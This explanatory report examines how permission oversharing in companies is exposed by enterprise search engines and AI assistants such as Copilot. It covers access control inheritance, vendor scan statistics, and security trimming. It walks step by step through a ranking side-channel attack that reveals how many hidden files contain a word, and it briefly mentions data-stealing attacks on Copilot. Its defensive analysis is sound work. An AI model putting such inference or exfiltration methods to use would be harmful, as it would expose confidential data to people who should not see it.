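# What earlier enterprise search rollouts predict about AI assistant oversharing

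## What is oversharing, and how can a tool expose files without breaking any permission?

Oversharing means that people in an organisation have permission to open files that the owner or the organisation did not intend them to see. It can last for years without consequence, because a file that nobody can find does little harm. Trouble tends to start when the organisation installs a tool that finds files well, such as an enterprise search engine or an AI assistant. An enterprise search engine indexes internal files, mail and databases for the organisation's staff. An AI assistant is a language model that answers employees' questions by retrieving and summarising the same material.

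Suppose a payroll manager saves a spreadsheet of salaries in a shared folder in 2014. Three department heads need it quickly, so the manager shares the folder with "everyone". The manager later leaves the company, and nobody opens the spreadsheet, which is four folders down, for ten years. Then the company buys an AI assistant, and an employee preparing for a pay review asks it what people in the same grade usually earn. The assistant searches everything this employee has permission to open, finds the spreadsheet and replies with colleagues' names and salaries.

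The case is fictional, but it closely follows warnings from people in the industry. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes a site of sensitive HR documents, open to all staff, that nobody notices until someone asks Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, a question that matches it. The guide calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot but gives no figures to support this, and Microsoft sells tools for finding overshared files. The software developer Willison (2024) gave the example question "how much does everyone get paid here?" and called this a problem of AI systems "working exactly as advertised". Willison also pointed out that companies had similar worries about the Google Search Appliance, a search product for internal files, more than twenty years earlier. A video about Copilot leaking layoff plans that went viral in late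 2026 was a joke, but John (2026) reported in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security experts consider the risk real.

### How permissions work, and how they widen

A permission is a rule that sets which people or groups may open a file. Systems usually store it in an access control list attached to the file, folder or site. Most entries in these lists are groups, because few administrators want to maintain lists of individual names for thousands of employees. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for company sites and document libraries, creates three groups for a new team site: visitors, who can read; members, who can edit; and owners, who have full control. Another group, "Everyone except external users", automatically includes every account the organisation adds, according to Microsoft's documentation. If the owner of a team site connected to a Microsoft 365 group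 sets it to "Public", "Everyone except external users" gets permission to edit by default, so any colleague can change the site's contents as well as read them.

The idea of a group that covers everyone is older than cloud storage. On company Windows networks, the "Everyone" group included every identity in the domain. Microsoft kept that behaviour in Microsoft 365, where the group also included external users for a time.

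Inheritance also saves administrators work. A document takes its permissions from the folder or library that holds it, and the library takes them from the site. Microsoft's *Understand permission inheritance* describes the same scheme for ordinary Windows folders. When someone shares a single document in SharePoint, according to Microsoft's support guide, the system breaks inheritance for that document, copies the existing permissions onto it and adds the new people. Later changes to the parent's permissions generally don't affect the document, although removing a person or group from the parent altogether does. The library's permissions page shows the owner a notice that some items may have their own permissions, and the owner has to click through to see which ones.

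Sharing a folder can undo a deliberate restriction on a file inside it. In current versions of SharePoint, sharing a folder also shares everything in it, including items with their own permissions, and Microsoft provides no way to turn this off. Microsoft's *Sharing SharePoint folder items with unique permissions* adds that this grants permissions but never removes them. So if a manager restricts a file to two people and a colleague later shares the folder containing it with a department, the whole department can open the file.

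These grants add up. In a notice about its sharing controls, Microsoft (2026) defines effective access as the most permissive combination of direct, inherited, group-based and link-based permissions. Write D, I, G and L for the sets of people whom each of those routes lets in. The people who can open the file are then

D ∪ I ∪ G ∪ L,

and cutting D down to three managers achieves nothing if G is the whole company.

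The last of those routes, the sharing link, exposes less to an assistant than sharing with the "everyone" group does. SharePoint offers links that work for anyone, for people in the organisation, or for specific people. According to Microsoft's guide to links, creating an organisation-wide link does not put the file into search results or Copilot. Each person must first open the link, although the system does this automatically for up to 100 individual recipients when the sender uses the built-in sharing tools, email or a Teams chat. Content shared with the "everyone" group needs no such step. A Microsoft employee, answering a customer's question in June 2025, confirmed that Copilot will return this content unless an administrator has blocked it by other means.

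A Microsoft blog post by alexpozin (2024), in *From Oversharing to Optimization*, names five common causes of the problem:

- site privacy settings that admit the whole organisation
- a default sharing option of "everyone"
- broken inheritance
- use of the "Everyone except external users" group
- sites and files without sensitivity labels

Microsoft was still presenting the same five causes in 2026. The list is based on the company's conversations with customers and does not show how common each cause is. The last item, a missing label, differs from the others because it does not give anyone access. It is the absence of a safeguard that Microsoft sells.

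Some of these causes began as the vendor's own defaults. For years, Microsoft gave each new user of OneDrive for Business, its storage for individual employees, a folder called "Shared with Everyone". All colleagues could edit the files in it by default, according to Wilson's *Restore the Shared with Everyone folder in OneDrive for Business* (2015). Microsoft stopped creating the folder for new users on 1 August 2015 because of confusion and "unintentional sharing". The "everyone" group remained elsewhere in OneDrive. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Removes EEEU Permission from OneDrive for Business Accounts* (2020), Microsoft left it out of the site permissions of accounts created from August 2019 and began removing it from older accounts in late 2020. That article cautioned that the entry had not opened the owner's whole document library to colleagues. But the library must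 have been open in some accounts, because Microsoft's *We will remove the EEEU sharing permission from root web* (2025) announced that the group would also be removed from the default document library, and said it was there inadvertently. The company planned to finish by the end of September 2025.

### What the index and the assistant do

A search index is like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it lists the documents that contain it. Suppose the list for "salary" is {12, 87, 305} and the list for "grade" is {87, 305, 411}. A search for both words finds the overlap, {87, 305}, without opening any files.

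A company's search engine has to intersect that result with one more list, the documents this employee may open. If that list is {12, 87, 600}, the employee sees only document 87. *Other types of indexes*, a section of a 2008 textbook on search, illustrates the need for this with a payroll example, in which authorised managers should be able to find the salary roster but a junior employee should not. This filtering is called security trimming, and engines do it either with permissions stored in the index (early binding) or by checking each result afterwards (late binding). If document 87 is the payroll manager's spreadsheet and its access control list includes "everyone", both methods will correctly show it to the employee.

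Keyword search still requires people to know or guess the words a file contains. Newer systems add a semantic index, which represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and places texts with similar meanings close together. In Microsoft's example of how Copilot's semantic index works, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". Similarly, a question about what people earn can find a spreadsheet headed "remuneration". Copilot's organisation-wide index automatically adds new documents every day from SharePoint sites that two or more users can access. Administrators can exclude a site, but they cannot turn semantic indexing off.

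An AI assistant adds a language model to this search. According to Microsoft's account of Copilot's architecture, when an employee types a question, the software searches the files, mail and chats that the employee may open, and adds relevant material to the question before passing it to the model. The model then writes the employee an answer from the combined text. It need not have learned anyone's salary in training, because the software supplies the figures with the question. The software checks permissions during the search, using the rights of the person asking. In the payroll case, this check and every other step work as designed.

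### Obscurity and least privilege

The spreadsheet was protected for ten years because it was hard to find. Relying on that difficulty instead of a permission that blocks access is security through obscurity, which people rarely choose as a policy. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the believable example of a budgeting site at a fictional electronics company. The site's owner has never set proper permissions because most employees do not know it exists. A marketing specialist then asks Copilot about budgets and receives an answer drawn from the site.

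Computer scientists had warned against this kind of reliance long before. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles. One of them, open design, holds that protection should not depend on "the ignorance of potential attackers". This principle concerns secrecy about how a mechanism works, so applying it to a file's location stretches it a little. The paper's idea of "work factor", the effort needed to get past a barrier, fits the payroll folder more closely. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which might be enough to stop someone who must type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Similarly, burying a file four folders deep protected it from colleagues who had to browse, but no longer does once a machine does the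 searching.

Saltzer and Schroeder counted ignorance, along with contracts and barbed wire fences, among the outside measures that may supply some of the protection a system needs. An organisation that had kept loose permissions for a decade without incident was not being irrational, but its safety depended on nobody installing a better search tool.

The standard remedy for oversharing is least privilege, another of the eight principles. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder cite the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example. They also recommended denying access unless someone grants it, because people soon notice when a system wrongly refuses access but may not notice in normal use when it wrongly allows it. Excess permissions tend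 to pile up because employees have no reason to find out that they can open files they don't need.

Least privilege can prevent useful sharing. One reader who commented on the Office 365 for IT Pros article had deliberately used the "Shared with Everyone" folder for years so that colleagues they had never met might find useful work. This was broad sharing but not oversharing, because the owner intended it. Yet that folder and the payroll manager's could carry exactly the same permission, because an access control list does not record what the owner wanted. Saltzer and Schroeder defined "unauthorized" release as release against the wishes of whoever controls the information. By that definition, the employee who reads the salaries receives an unauthorised release, even though the system authorised it.

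### Three different failures

In the payroll case, the software correctly enforces a permission that is too broad. Software can also fail to enforce a correct permission. A search engine might list a file that the user isn't allowed to open, or reveal the file's existence, which can itself be sensitive. The leak may also be indirect. *Other types of indexes* raises the question of whether a spelling corrector could compromise security if it draws its suggestions from documents the user isn't allowed to see.

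Outsiders can also trick the software into handing over data. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a weakness that could have let attackers steal data after a single click. In December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three related methods, collectively called ReLeak, that are "zero-click", meaning they require no action from the victim.

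These problems need different repairs. A vendor can change its software to fix faulty enforcement or close a hole that outsiders exploit. It cannot fix the payroll folder that way, short of revoking a whole class of permissions as Microsoft did in OneDrive, because it does not know who should have access. Somebody at the company has to decide that. What follows is mainly about overbroad permissions. The other failures still matter, because an intruder who takes over an employee's account can use the assistant to search everything that account is allowed to open, and oversharing increases the number of files it can open.

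Two technologies are meant to supply information that permissions lack. One is the sensitivity label, a marking such as "Confidential" attached to a file or email. It records how sensitive the content is, while a permission records who may open it. Other software can read the label and act on it, for example by encrypting the file.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive content, in stored files or in transit, and reports or blocks its misuse. When Microsoft compared its own Copilot with rival AI tools, a DLP policy combined with a label stopped Copilot from processing a sensitive file, but the rival tools, acting for the same user, could still open it.

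## What did organisations find when they first searched and scanned their own files?

Organisations found real files like the invented payroll spreadsheet when they first ran search engines on their own storage, and again when they ran software that counts overshared files. Most accounts of the searches are recollections by people who worked on them. Nearly all the figures from the scans come from companies that sell such scans.

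### What the first searches turned up

In the summer of 2000, the search consultant Stephen Arnold helped test an index of the US federal government's public websites shortly before its release. One of his queries returned a document that, when opened in an editor, clearly stated that it was not for the public. The document was removed from the crawl (the automated collection of pages for the index) and from the index itself. Arnold described the episode in ArnoldIT's *"Black Holes" in Enterprise Information* (2008), where he admitted that the memory was "hazy" but recalled that the test queries had also returned much other material that did not seem to belong on a public server.

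These files were more exposed than the payroll folder, since anyone on the internet who had the address could open them. Deleting the index entry once again made the document hard to find, but anyone with the address could still open it unless somebody also took it off the server, which Arnold does not mention.

Arnold claimed that test crawls "almost always" cause some excitement. The post lists what an organisation may find in its own storage, including emails about pay, health and job performance, and marked-up budgets that differ from the versions filed with a regulator. It gives no count of crawls and only the one example. Arnold also had a commercial interest, as the post advises organisations without security and legal staff to hire a consultant before they start indexing.

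In a white paper that appeared as KMWorld's *Restricted Access*, the search engine vendor Vivísimo described the problem in general terms. Its example is a system with millions of files, some of them confidential and unprotected. A malicious user going through the files one by one, at ten seconds each, would need about 2,800 hours for every million, but with a search engine could simply type "list of passwords" or "salary of John Doe". Vivísimo concluded that a search engine can "expedite the process of revealing security holes". It argued that the organisation has to deal with links to sensitive content at the source, rather than have the search engine hide them.

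KMWorld, a trade magazine, published the white paper without a date. If the magazine's website numbered its articles in order of publication, the paper is older than May 2008, because its article number is 35963 and KMWorld's *Access With Security Safely* (2008), from a May 2008 collection, is number 48838. KMWorld labelled the paper as an advertisement. Much of it explains how Vivísimo's own search engine handles security, so the company had something to gain from warning that search exposes embarrassing files. The paper describes no customer or rollout, so it is evidence of what people in the business expected, not of what anyone found.

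In KMWorld's *The Enterprise Search "Essay Test"*, probably from about May 2008, several people from search companies answered a question about balancing open access with the need to know. Jerome Pesenti said that the first thing people notice when they deploy company-wide search is "how much content is openly available". Pesenti had co-founded Vivísimo, so this and the earlier comment come from the same company. John McCormick agreed that a good search tool will expose the "existing frailties" of an organisation's information systems.

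In the same feature, Harald Jellum said that customers who brought in enterprise search rarely had a need-to-know policy and usually gave their staff wide access with minimal restrictions. Some of the open content that surprised Pesenti's customers may therefore have been open on purpose, so their surprise alone doesn't show that colleagues could read files the owners wanted to keep from them.

John Gillies, who had worked on a search rollout at a law firm, wrote a series of posts on the subject for the International Legal Technology Association. In *Enterprise Search Implementation, Step 4* (2011), he reported that law firms installing search "typically" discover sensitive content in parts of the document system that everyone in the firm can open. His examples include memos about how partners divide the profits, what junior lawyers earn, and performance reviews. He added that members of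 management committees quite often filed confidential emails to each other in open locations.

Gillies also listed search terms for finding such files, and terms like "bonus allocation", "partner admission", "resignation" and "termination letter" give some idea of what firms worried about finding. Gillies suggested searching for wills, divorce papers and letters about personal income tax too, because lawyers had saved private documents in the firm's system. Before the search engine arrived, nobody would realistically have come across any of these files, and Gillies called this "security through obscurity".

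This is the most useful of the early accounts. Gillies was writing for peers about to attempt the same project, and was not selling a search engine or a permission tool. A few months earlier, Gillies had spoken about the risks of enterprise search on a conference panel with a knowledge manager from another large law firm and a vice-president of the search company Autonomy, so the word "typically" in the post may reflect more than one firm's experience. But Gillies does not say in the post how many firms that was, how many files they found, or whether any employee had read them.

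All of these people also wrote about searches that had found something embarrassing. Firms whose searches found nothing of the kind had no story to publish, and nobody counted them. The accounts show that the problem was familiar to people in the trade by 2011 at the latest, but not what share of rollouts ran into it.

### What security staff feared in 2014

A 2014 survey by Varonis, a company that sells software for finding and correcting excessive file permissions, measured the opinions of more than 300 IT security professionals. *Enterprise Search Adoption Slowed by Security Concerns* (Eddy, 2014) reports that only 38% said their organisations had invested in enterprise search or planned to. The biggest obstacle, named by 68%, was the risk that employees would find and open files they should not have permission to view. In response to a related question, 30% said they were uncomfortable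 letting a search engine into their data because it would expose holes in security.

Respondents also named the accuracy of results (36%), getting staff to use the tool (29%) and the difficulty of indexing everything (24%) as obstacles. These figures and the 68% add up to 157%, so if they come from a single question, respondents could choose more than one answer. In that case, the 68% is the share who considered exposure a major obstacle, not the share who ranked it first. Cost mattered less. When Varonis asked respondents why their organisations had no enterprise search, 28% said it was too expensive, 15% said it was hard to deploy, and another 15% thought the search built into existing systems was good enough.

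*Enterprise search adoption remains low* (Alsop, 2014) reports that Varonis surveyed people at two security events, the RSA Conference in February and Infosecurity Europe in April. Because these respondents think about leaks as part of their jobs, they probably put less weight on the quality of search results than sales managers would have.

Varonis, the survey's sponsor, sold permission tools and released its own enterprise search engine that year. Dark Reading's *Varonis Unveils DatAnswers* (2014) presented the engine as a way to search company files "without sacrificing security". The survey's finding that most security staff consider ordinary search engines dangerous would help Varonis sell its own.

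Most respondents were not confident that their organisation's existing permissions were accurate, even if a search engine applied them perfectly. This answer is harder to attribute to the sponsor's interests, because the respondents had some responsibility for the permissions and were admitting a weakness in their own work. More than 60% also had trouble finding at least one document every week, so going without search caused them problems too.

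If the low adoption figure is even roughly right, most of these organisations had not yet tested their permissions with a good search engine, and many had held back because they feared the result. For some of them, an AI assistant ten years later may have been the first tool to search all their files at once.

### How a scan counts exposed files

Data governance software tracks what an organisation stores and who can open it. Like some DLP products, it can scan a whole file store and count the exposed files, whereas a search engine finds only those that match a query. The scan produces two lists and looks for overlap between them.

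The software lists open files by reading the access control list of every folder and marking those that admit a group covering all staff, such as Everyone, Domain Users or Authenticated Users on a company Windows network. The software has to check the whole folder tree, because a folder several levels down can have permissions that do not show at the top. Varonis (2017) found that about 10% of folders combined inherited permissions with extra entries of their own.

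The software builds the list of sensitive files by opening each file and looking for content such as credit card numbers, health records or personal details covered by privacy law. A sample Varonis assessment for a fictional company, Acme, first inventories folders, files, permissions and accounts, then identifies the sensitive data that too many people can open.

Suppose a company has 1,000 files. The scan finds that 200 of them are open to everyone and that 50 contain something sensitive. Six files are on both lists. Three percentages then describe the same company:

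- 20% of all files are open to everyone (200 of 1,000)
- 12% of the sensitive files are open to everyone (6 of 50)
- 3% of the open files are sensitive (6 of 200)

A vendor can put any of these on the cover of a report, and they sound very different.

Microsoft's Copilot assessment flags files without a sensitivity label and files with permissions that "exceed what the content's sensitivity warrants", as well as this overlap. The permissions test requires somebody to decide how many readers each kind of document should have.

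The content detectors used in scans miss some sensitive files and flag some harmless ones. Scans also cannot detect whether a file's owner meant to share it. A list of first-aiders with their mobile numbers may count as exposed personal data, even though its creator wanted everyone in the building to have it. The counts below are therefore of files that look sensitive and are open to everyone, which is close to oversharing but not quite the same.

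### Varonis's counts, 2017 to 2021

Varonis has published the longest series of scans. Every year the company carries out risk assessments for customers and potential customers, and its reports summarise a sample of them. The 2017 report covers 80 assessments from 2016, with 2.8 billion files in 236.5 million folders. Varonis' *Data Under Attack* (2018) covers 130 organisations and 6.2 billion files.

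In 2021 Varonis published reports on individual industries. Its *2021 Healthcare Data Risk Report* (2021) covered 58 hospitals, drug companies and biotechnology firms. Its *The 2021 Financial Data Risk Report* (2021) covered banks and insurers, with a sample of 56 companies according to FStech's *Report warns of FS data leak risk*. A manufacturing report covered 50 companies, and its findings appeared in Israel Defense's *Industrial data security at risk* and TechRadar's *Many employees can access millions of company files on their first day*.

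| Report | Organisations | Open to all staff | Sensitive files open to all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varonis, 2017 | 80 | 20% of folders | 47% of organisations had at least 1,000; 22% had at least 12,000 |
| Varonis, 2018 | 130 | 21% of folders | 41% had more than 1,000 |
| Varonis, healthcare, 2021 | 58 | 19% of files | 55% had at least 1,000; average about 31,000 |
| Varonis, finance, 2021 | 56 | 20% of folders | nearly two-thirds had at least 1,000 |
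| Manufacturing, 2021 (Israel Defense, TechRadar) | 50 | about a fifth of files | 40% had more than 1,000; average over 27,000 |

The share of files or folders open to all staff is about a fifth in report after report, but a single large organisation can shift that figure considerably. The 2017 report's 20% is a pooled figure, based on 48 million open folders out of 236.5 million. One of its examples is an insurance firm where every employee could open 35% of 86.4 million folders, or about 30 million. If this insurer was one of the 80 organisations in the sample, as the report implies, it accounted for more than 60% of all the open folders, and the share across the other 79 was about 12%.

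Exposure varied so widely between organisations that the average is a poor guide to any single one. At a real estate firm, all employees could open 80% of the folders. At a government body, only 29 of 290,000 folders were open to all employees, and the scan found no sensitive files open to everyone.

The counts of sensitive files are even more lopsided. In 2017 Varonis found 2,665,321 sensitive files open to everyone across 80 organisations, an average of about 33,000 each. Yet 53% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000, so the average was more than thirty times the median. One insurance company had over a million such files.

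The average in the healthcare report is also well above the median. Varonis stated on the cover that the average healthcare worker can open 31,000 sensitive files on the first day of work. But 45% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 exposed sensitive files and another 22% had between 1,000 and 10,000, so a new employee at the median organisation could open fewer than 10,000. The report also found that small organisations exposed 22% of their sensitive files, compared with 11% at large ones, but only four small organisations were included.

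The number of folders a company has explains some of the more alarming figures. According to the 2018 report, 58% of companies had more than 100,000 folders open to everyone. A company with 21% of its folders open would reach that level with about 476,000 folders in total, and the average company in the sample had more than 3.5 million.

The healthcare report also contains two counts that are hard to reconcile. It gives averages of 11.2 million open files per organisation and 50 terabytes scanned, which works out at about 223,000 open files per terabyte. Another table gives 15,490 exposed files per terabyte. Different ways of averaging could account for some of the difference, but hardly for a factor of 14, and the report does not explain it.

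Varonis describes its samples as random, and they may be, but it drew them from organisations that already had a Varonis product or were thinking of buying one. Some of them must have come because they suspected a problem. Companies that had never thought about permissions are missing, and they could be worse off than the ones Varonis saw. According to the 2017 report, an assessment usually covers only some of an organisation's systems, so the result also depends on which ones someone picked. The bias could run in either direction, although Varonis clearly has an interest in reporting large numbers.

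Despite these reservations, the reports support Gillies's account at a scale that no law firm could. In each report, at least four organisations in ten had a thousand or more apparently sensitive files that any employee could open. Even if half of those files were false alarms or open on purpose, each of these organisations would still have had hundreds left.

### Scans since the arrival of AI assistants

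Later scans moved from company file servers to cloud storage. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that 81% of organisations had exposed sensitive data, based on more than 700 Varonis assessments of services such as Microsoft 365, Box and Salesforce. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) covered 1,000 organisations and found that 90% had sensitive files exposed to all employees through Copilot. The average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to everyone.

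The 47% from 2017 and the 90% from 2025 are based on different thresholds, so they don't show that exposure nearly doubled. In 2017, an organisation counted only if it had at least 1,000 exposed files. The 2025 report gives no minimum, so a single file may have been enough. The 2025 average of 25,000 is also hard to compare with the earlier averages, because it counts folders instead of files, and one folder can hold any number of files.

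The two healthcare reports can't establish a trend either, because their scans evidently covered different kinds of storage. In 2021 the average organisation had about 31,000 exposed sensitive files. The 2025 edition, which covered 98 organisations, found an average of more than 48,000 exposed folders with sensitive data, as 24x7 reported. But those organisations had nearly one billion files in total, or about 10 million each, compared with 54 million each in 2021.

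Two other claims in the 2025 report deserve less weight. The first is the headline that 99% of organisations have sensitive data "dangerously exposed to AI tools", because Varonis does not define dangerous exposure. The second is that an imaginary insurance company, where 2,000 employees each type 20 prompts a day, five days a week, would create 200,000 chances a week for sensitive data to leak. Varonis counts every prompt as a chance, but most would be requests to tidy up an email or summarise a meeting, so the total only measures how much employees use the assistant.

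Concentric AI, another seller of data security software, published figures that look much worse. Its *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* (2025) used data from its customers from the first half of 2025. On average, 57% of the records that these customers had shared with their whole organisation contained sensitive information, and in financial services the average was 71%.

This is the third percentage from the earlier example, the share of open files that are sensitive. In the healthcare organisations that Varonis scanned in 2021, about 31,000 of 11.2 million open files were sensitive, which works out to roughly 0.3%. Concentric AI's figure is some 200 times higher, but the two companies counted different things. Varonis counted every file in any folder open to a group such as Everyone, and old file servers hold many files that nobody would call documents. Concentric AI counted records with organisation-wide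 sharing links, which somebody had created for a reason. The companies also use different detectors and presumably define "sensitive" differently.

Concentric AI's method raises its averages further. The company removed outliers and left out all values below 1,000, assuming that its customers had already fixed those problems. If four customers had 200, 500, 4,000 and 8,000 exposed records, their average would be 3,175, but leaving out the two low values would raise it to 6,000. The company does not disclose how many customers the report covers or how many values fell below the 1,000 cutoff.

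The 57% is also a poor guide to what Copilot might reveal, because Copilot can retrieve a file shared through an organisation-wide link only for colleagues who have opened the link. Many of the records that Concentric AI counted were open to all staff, but Copilot could not retrieve them for most of those staff.

The newest count is from July 2026. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) reports that a typical Microsoft 365 environment has more than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee. Cyera sells data security software, and the announcement promotes a free scan. It cites "hundreds" of assessments but doesn't give the exact number, describe the method or explain "typical", which might mean the average or the median.

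Cyera's number is fairly close to the averages of 27,000 to 33,000 exposed files that Varonis found between 2017 and 2021. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the two companies scanned different systems for different customers with different detectors. Still, the newer scans show no sign that organisations had dealt with the problem by the time they installed assistants. A company about to install one could reasonably expect to find some sensitive files open to everyone, possibly thousands. The vendors' averages would be a bad estimate for that company, because a few very exposed organisations raise them.

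### How often did anyone open the files?

Investigators with nothing to sell have also found files of this kind. After a hotline complaint about the Milwaukee regional office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the department's inspector general published *Mishandling of Veterans’ Sensitive Personal Information on VA Shared Network Drives*. The investigators found veterans' personal information, some of it in files from 2016, on network drives where people could open it even if their work didn't require it. They called this a national issue because it went beyond Milwaukee (*VA Watchdog Calls Mishandling of Veterans' Personal Info a 'National Issue'*, 2019). IT staff told them that about 25,000 people with remote access could have reached the drives.

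A separate complaint, closer to the payroll case, came from an employee at a VA medical centre. The employee noticed that searching for colleagues on the internal network brought up documents and emails containing personal information. These included reference checks, interview questions, performance awards and details of veterans who were having surgery. The VA OIG confirmed that people with no business need could open sensitive personal information.

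These reviews make it much harder to dismiss warnings about overshared files as a sales pitch. But the 25,000 are people who could have opened the drives, and the vendors' figures count files that employees could have opened, so neither shows whether anyone did.

Varonis built its search engine on records of who used which files. According to Dark Reading, the software tracked "who is regularly accessing what content". The company could have used those records to count how many employees opened an exposed file that had nothing to do with their jobs, but its 2017, 2018 and 2021 healthcare reports contain no such figure.

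The Varonis reports suggest that many exposed files were not being used. Varonis classes data as stale if nobody has touched it for at least six months. In the 2017 report, about half of the data by volume was stale, and in the 2021 healthcare report, an average of 69% of each organisation's sensitive files were. If files open to everyone resemble the rest, most of them had not been used recently. That fits the idea that obscurity was protecting them, but an organisation installing an assistant can't rely on that protection, because files stay in a search index after people stop opening them.

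The closest thing to a measure of use is a survey that Varonis commissioned from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. *Employee Access to Sensitive Files Puts Critical Data at Risk* (Eddy, 2014) reported that 71% of the 1,110 employees surveyed said they had access to data they should not see, and that 54% described this access as frequent or very frequent. If the 54% refers only to those who had such access, it amounts to about 38% of all the employees surveyed. "Frequent access" could mean that they often opened such files or that they often noticed they could. Either way, the survey suggests that employees knew about a good deal of oversharing before AI assistants existed, and that fewer files were hidden by being hard to find than their employers assumed.

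Concentric AI's software observed Copilot itself "accessing" almost three million sensitive records per customer in six months. The company's report also gives an average of just over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation. If both figures cover the same period, that is nearly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, far more than an employee would read in one answer. "Accessing" probably includes everything the software touched while indexing or searching, most of which nobody saw. It also includes records the employee was entitled to use, such as a payroll manager's own spreadsheets.

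The direct evidence that assistants have shown employees the wrong files still consists of people's accounts. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John in December 2026 that the company had seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it, but he gave no number. Zenity sells software for policing AI agents and had raised $125 million that August.

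## How did search engines filter results by permission, and where did the filters leak?

To build one index for a whole organisation, an enterprise search engine's crawler needs an account that can read everything. *Enterprise Search*, a textbook chapter by Hawking, calls this "omniscient access". In *How Secure Is Your Search?* (2006), Leyba, who worked for IBM but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that a new index carries the crawler's access rights. Unless the engine filters results by each employee's permissions, every employee searches with the crawler's rights.

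### Early and late binding

Early binding copies the permissions along with the text. Vivísimo's white paper in KMWorld describes the steps:

1. The crawler reads each document and its access control list.
2. The index stores the groups on that list next to the document's words.
3. When an employee searches, the engine looks up the groups that employee belongs to.
4. The engine adds those groups to the query and returns only documents that match both the words and at least one group.

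When the index stores which users and groups may read each document, a search by John Doe in marketing becomes a search for his words AND (johndoe OR marketing OR public). In Vivísimo's engine, each stored group added only about as much work as one extra word in the document.

The index's copy of the permissions can go out of date between crawls. If the crawler runs at two in the morning and a manager removes the marketing group from a file at nine, people in marketing can still find the file until the next crawl. Someone who changes jobs also has to wait for a crawl before the new department's files appear in search.

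Copying permissions also means translating them. A database can restrict access to single columns, and a document system can limit access to certain dates, but an ordinary file system has neither kind of rule. Leyba warned that converting all these rules into one format might keep only the ones every system shares.

Late binding checks permissions at search time instead of storing them. The engine searches everything, ranks the matches and then checks with the system that holds each document whether the employee may open it. The check uses current permissions, so in Hawking's example an employee who changes roles at 5.00pm sees exactly the right documents at 5.01pm. Each system also applies its own rules, however complicated, so nobody has to translate them for the search engine.

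Checking permissions at query time, known as late binding, slows searches. Suppose 5,000 documents match a query and the employee has permission to open one in 50 of them. To fill a page with ten results, the engine has to check about 500 documents. If each check takes ten milliseconds, the page takes five seconds, and counting all the permitted results would take 50 seconds. Leyba considered this the main drawback and noted that it is worst for users who lack access to most of the results. Bailey, Hawking and Matson also found in a 2006 conference paper that late binding slowed searches. According to Hawking's summary, the delay was particularly bad when the original documents were on a distant network.

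Google's Search Appliance used late binding. In December 2006, its product manager argued in *Document-level security with Enterprise Search* (Mangtani, 2006) that early binding was impractical for most companies, for two reasons. Access control lists change often, so a stored copy becomes outdated and can cause "severe breaches in company security". There was also no widely implemented standard for reading permissions from different systems. Mangtani's example was Microsoft's new SharePoint search, a competing product, which enforced permissions only on content stored in SharePoint.

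The second reason was the stronger one in 2006, and Mangtani said that Google was itself working on a form of early binding that would rely on such standards. The first is correct about the mechanism but overstates the harm in ordinary cases. An employee with outdated access sees a title and a few lines of text in the results, but the original system checks permission again when the employee tries to open the file. That second check doesn't help if the search engine offers its own stored copy. Funnelback, another search engine, turns stored copies off when it filters individual documents by permission, according to its documentation, *Document level security*.

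Some vendors preferred speed, including Funnelback, which filters results using the permissions it recorded when it gathered the documents. Hyland's *Document Level Security* describes a search product that used a form of late binding until version 9.6 and then switched to early binding. One drawback of the old design was that it processed only enough results to fill the first page.

Leyba proposed combining the two methods. The index would store broad permissions, such as who may enter a repository, and the engine would check only the remaining results against the original system. IBM documented a search product that worked this way, but its export function did not support the final check. If someone searched a secure collection and exported the documents, the export included files that the check had removed from the on-screen results.

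### What the ranking gives away

Even a search engine that removes every forbidden file from its results can reveal what those files contain. *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) traces this leak to how engines rank results.

Most engines give rare words more weight than common ones, because a match on "bankruptcy" narrows a search more than a match on "meeting". The weight of a word T is

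w = log(|F| / |F_T|),

where |F| is the number of files in the index and |F_T| is the number that contain T. The engine calculates a file's score by multiplying this weight by a factor for the file's length and for how often the word appears in it. If the engine counts files across the whole index and trims the results afterwards, the score depends partly on files the user cannot open.

Suppose an index covers 100,000 files. An employee creates a file that contains only the word "redundancies", searches for that word and reads the file's score. Dividing out the factor for length gives a weight of 7.6. With natural logarithms, the number of files that contain the word, |F_T|, is 100,000 / e^7.6, or about 50. The employee can open only two of them, including the new one, and so learns that about 48 others contain the word.

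The employee can also work out the size of the index by using two files that contain one invented word and a third file that contains another. The weights of the two words are log(|F|/2) and log(|F|), which for 100,000 files are 10.820 and 11.513. The difference is always log 2, or 0.693. Dividing 11.513 by 0.693 gives 16.6, and 2 to the power of 16.6 is about 100,000. The employee can use the same files to find the average file length, which is needed for the length factor.

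Hiding the scores doesn't fix the leak, because the order of the results still reveals how many files contain a word. The employee creates one file with the word of interest and 1,000 files with an invented word, then searches for both words together. If the single file comes first, at most 1,000 files contain the word of interest. Repeating the search with different numbers of invented-word files gives the exact count. For more common words, Büttcher and Clarke described a longer version that gives a range, such as 10,990 to 11,111 for a word that appears in 11,000 files.

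A count of matching files can be valuable even to someone who can't read them. Büttcher and Clarke imagined an industrial spy who tracks the counts for chemical names to learn which chemicals a company uses in a new process. Singh, Srivatsa and Liu, in *Efficient and Secure Search of Enterprise File Systems*, gave the example of an employee who sees a sudden rise in the number of files containing "bankruptcy" and sells the company's shares.

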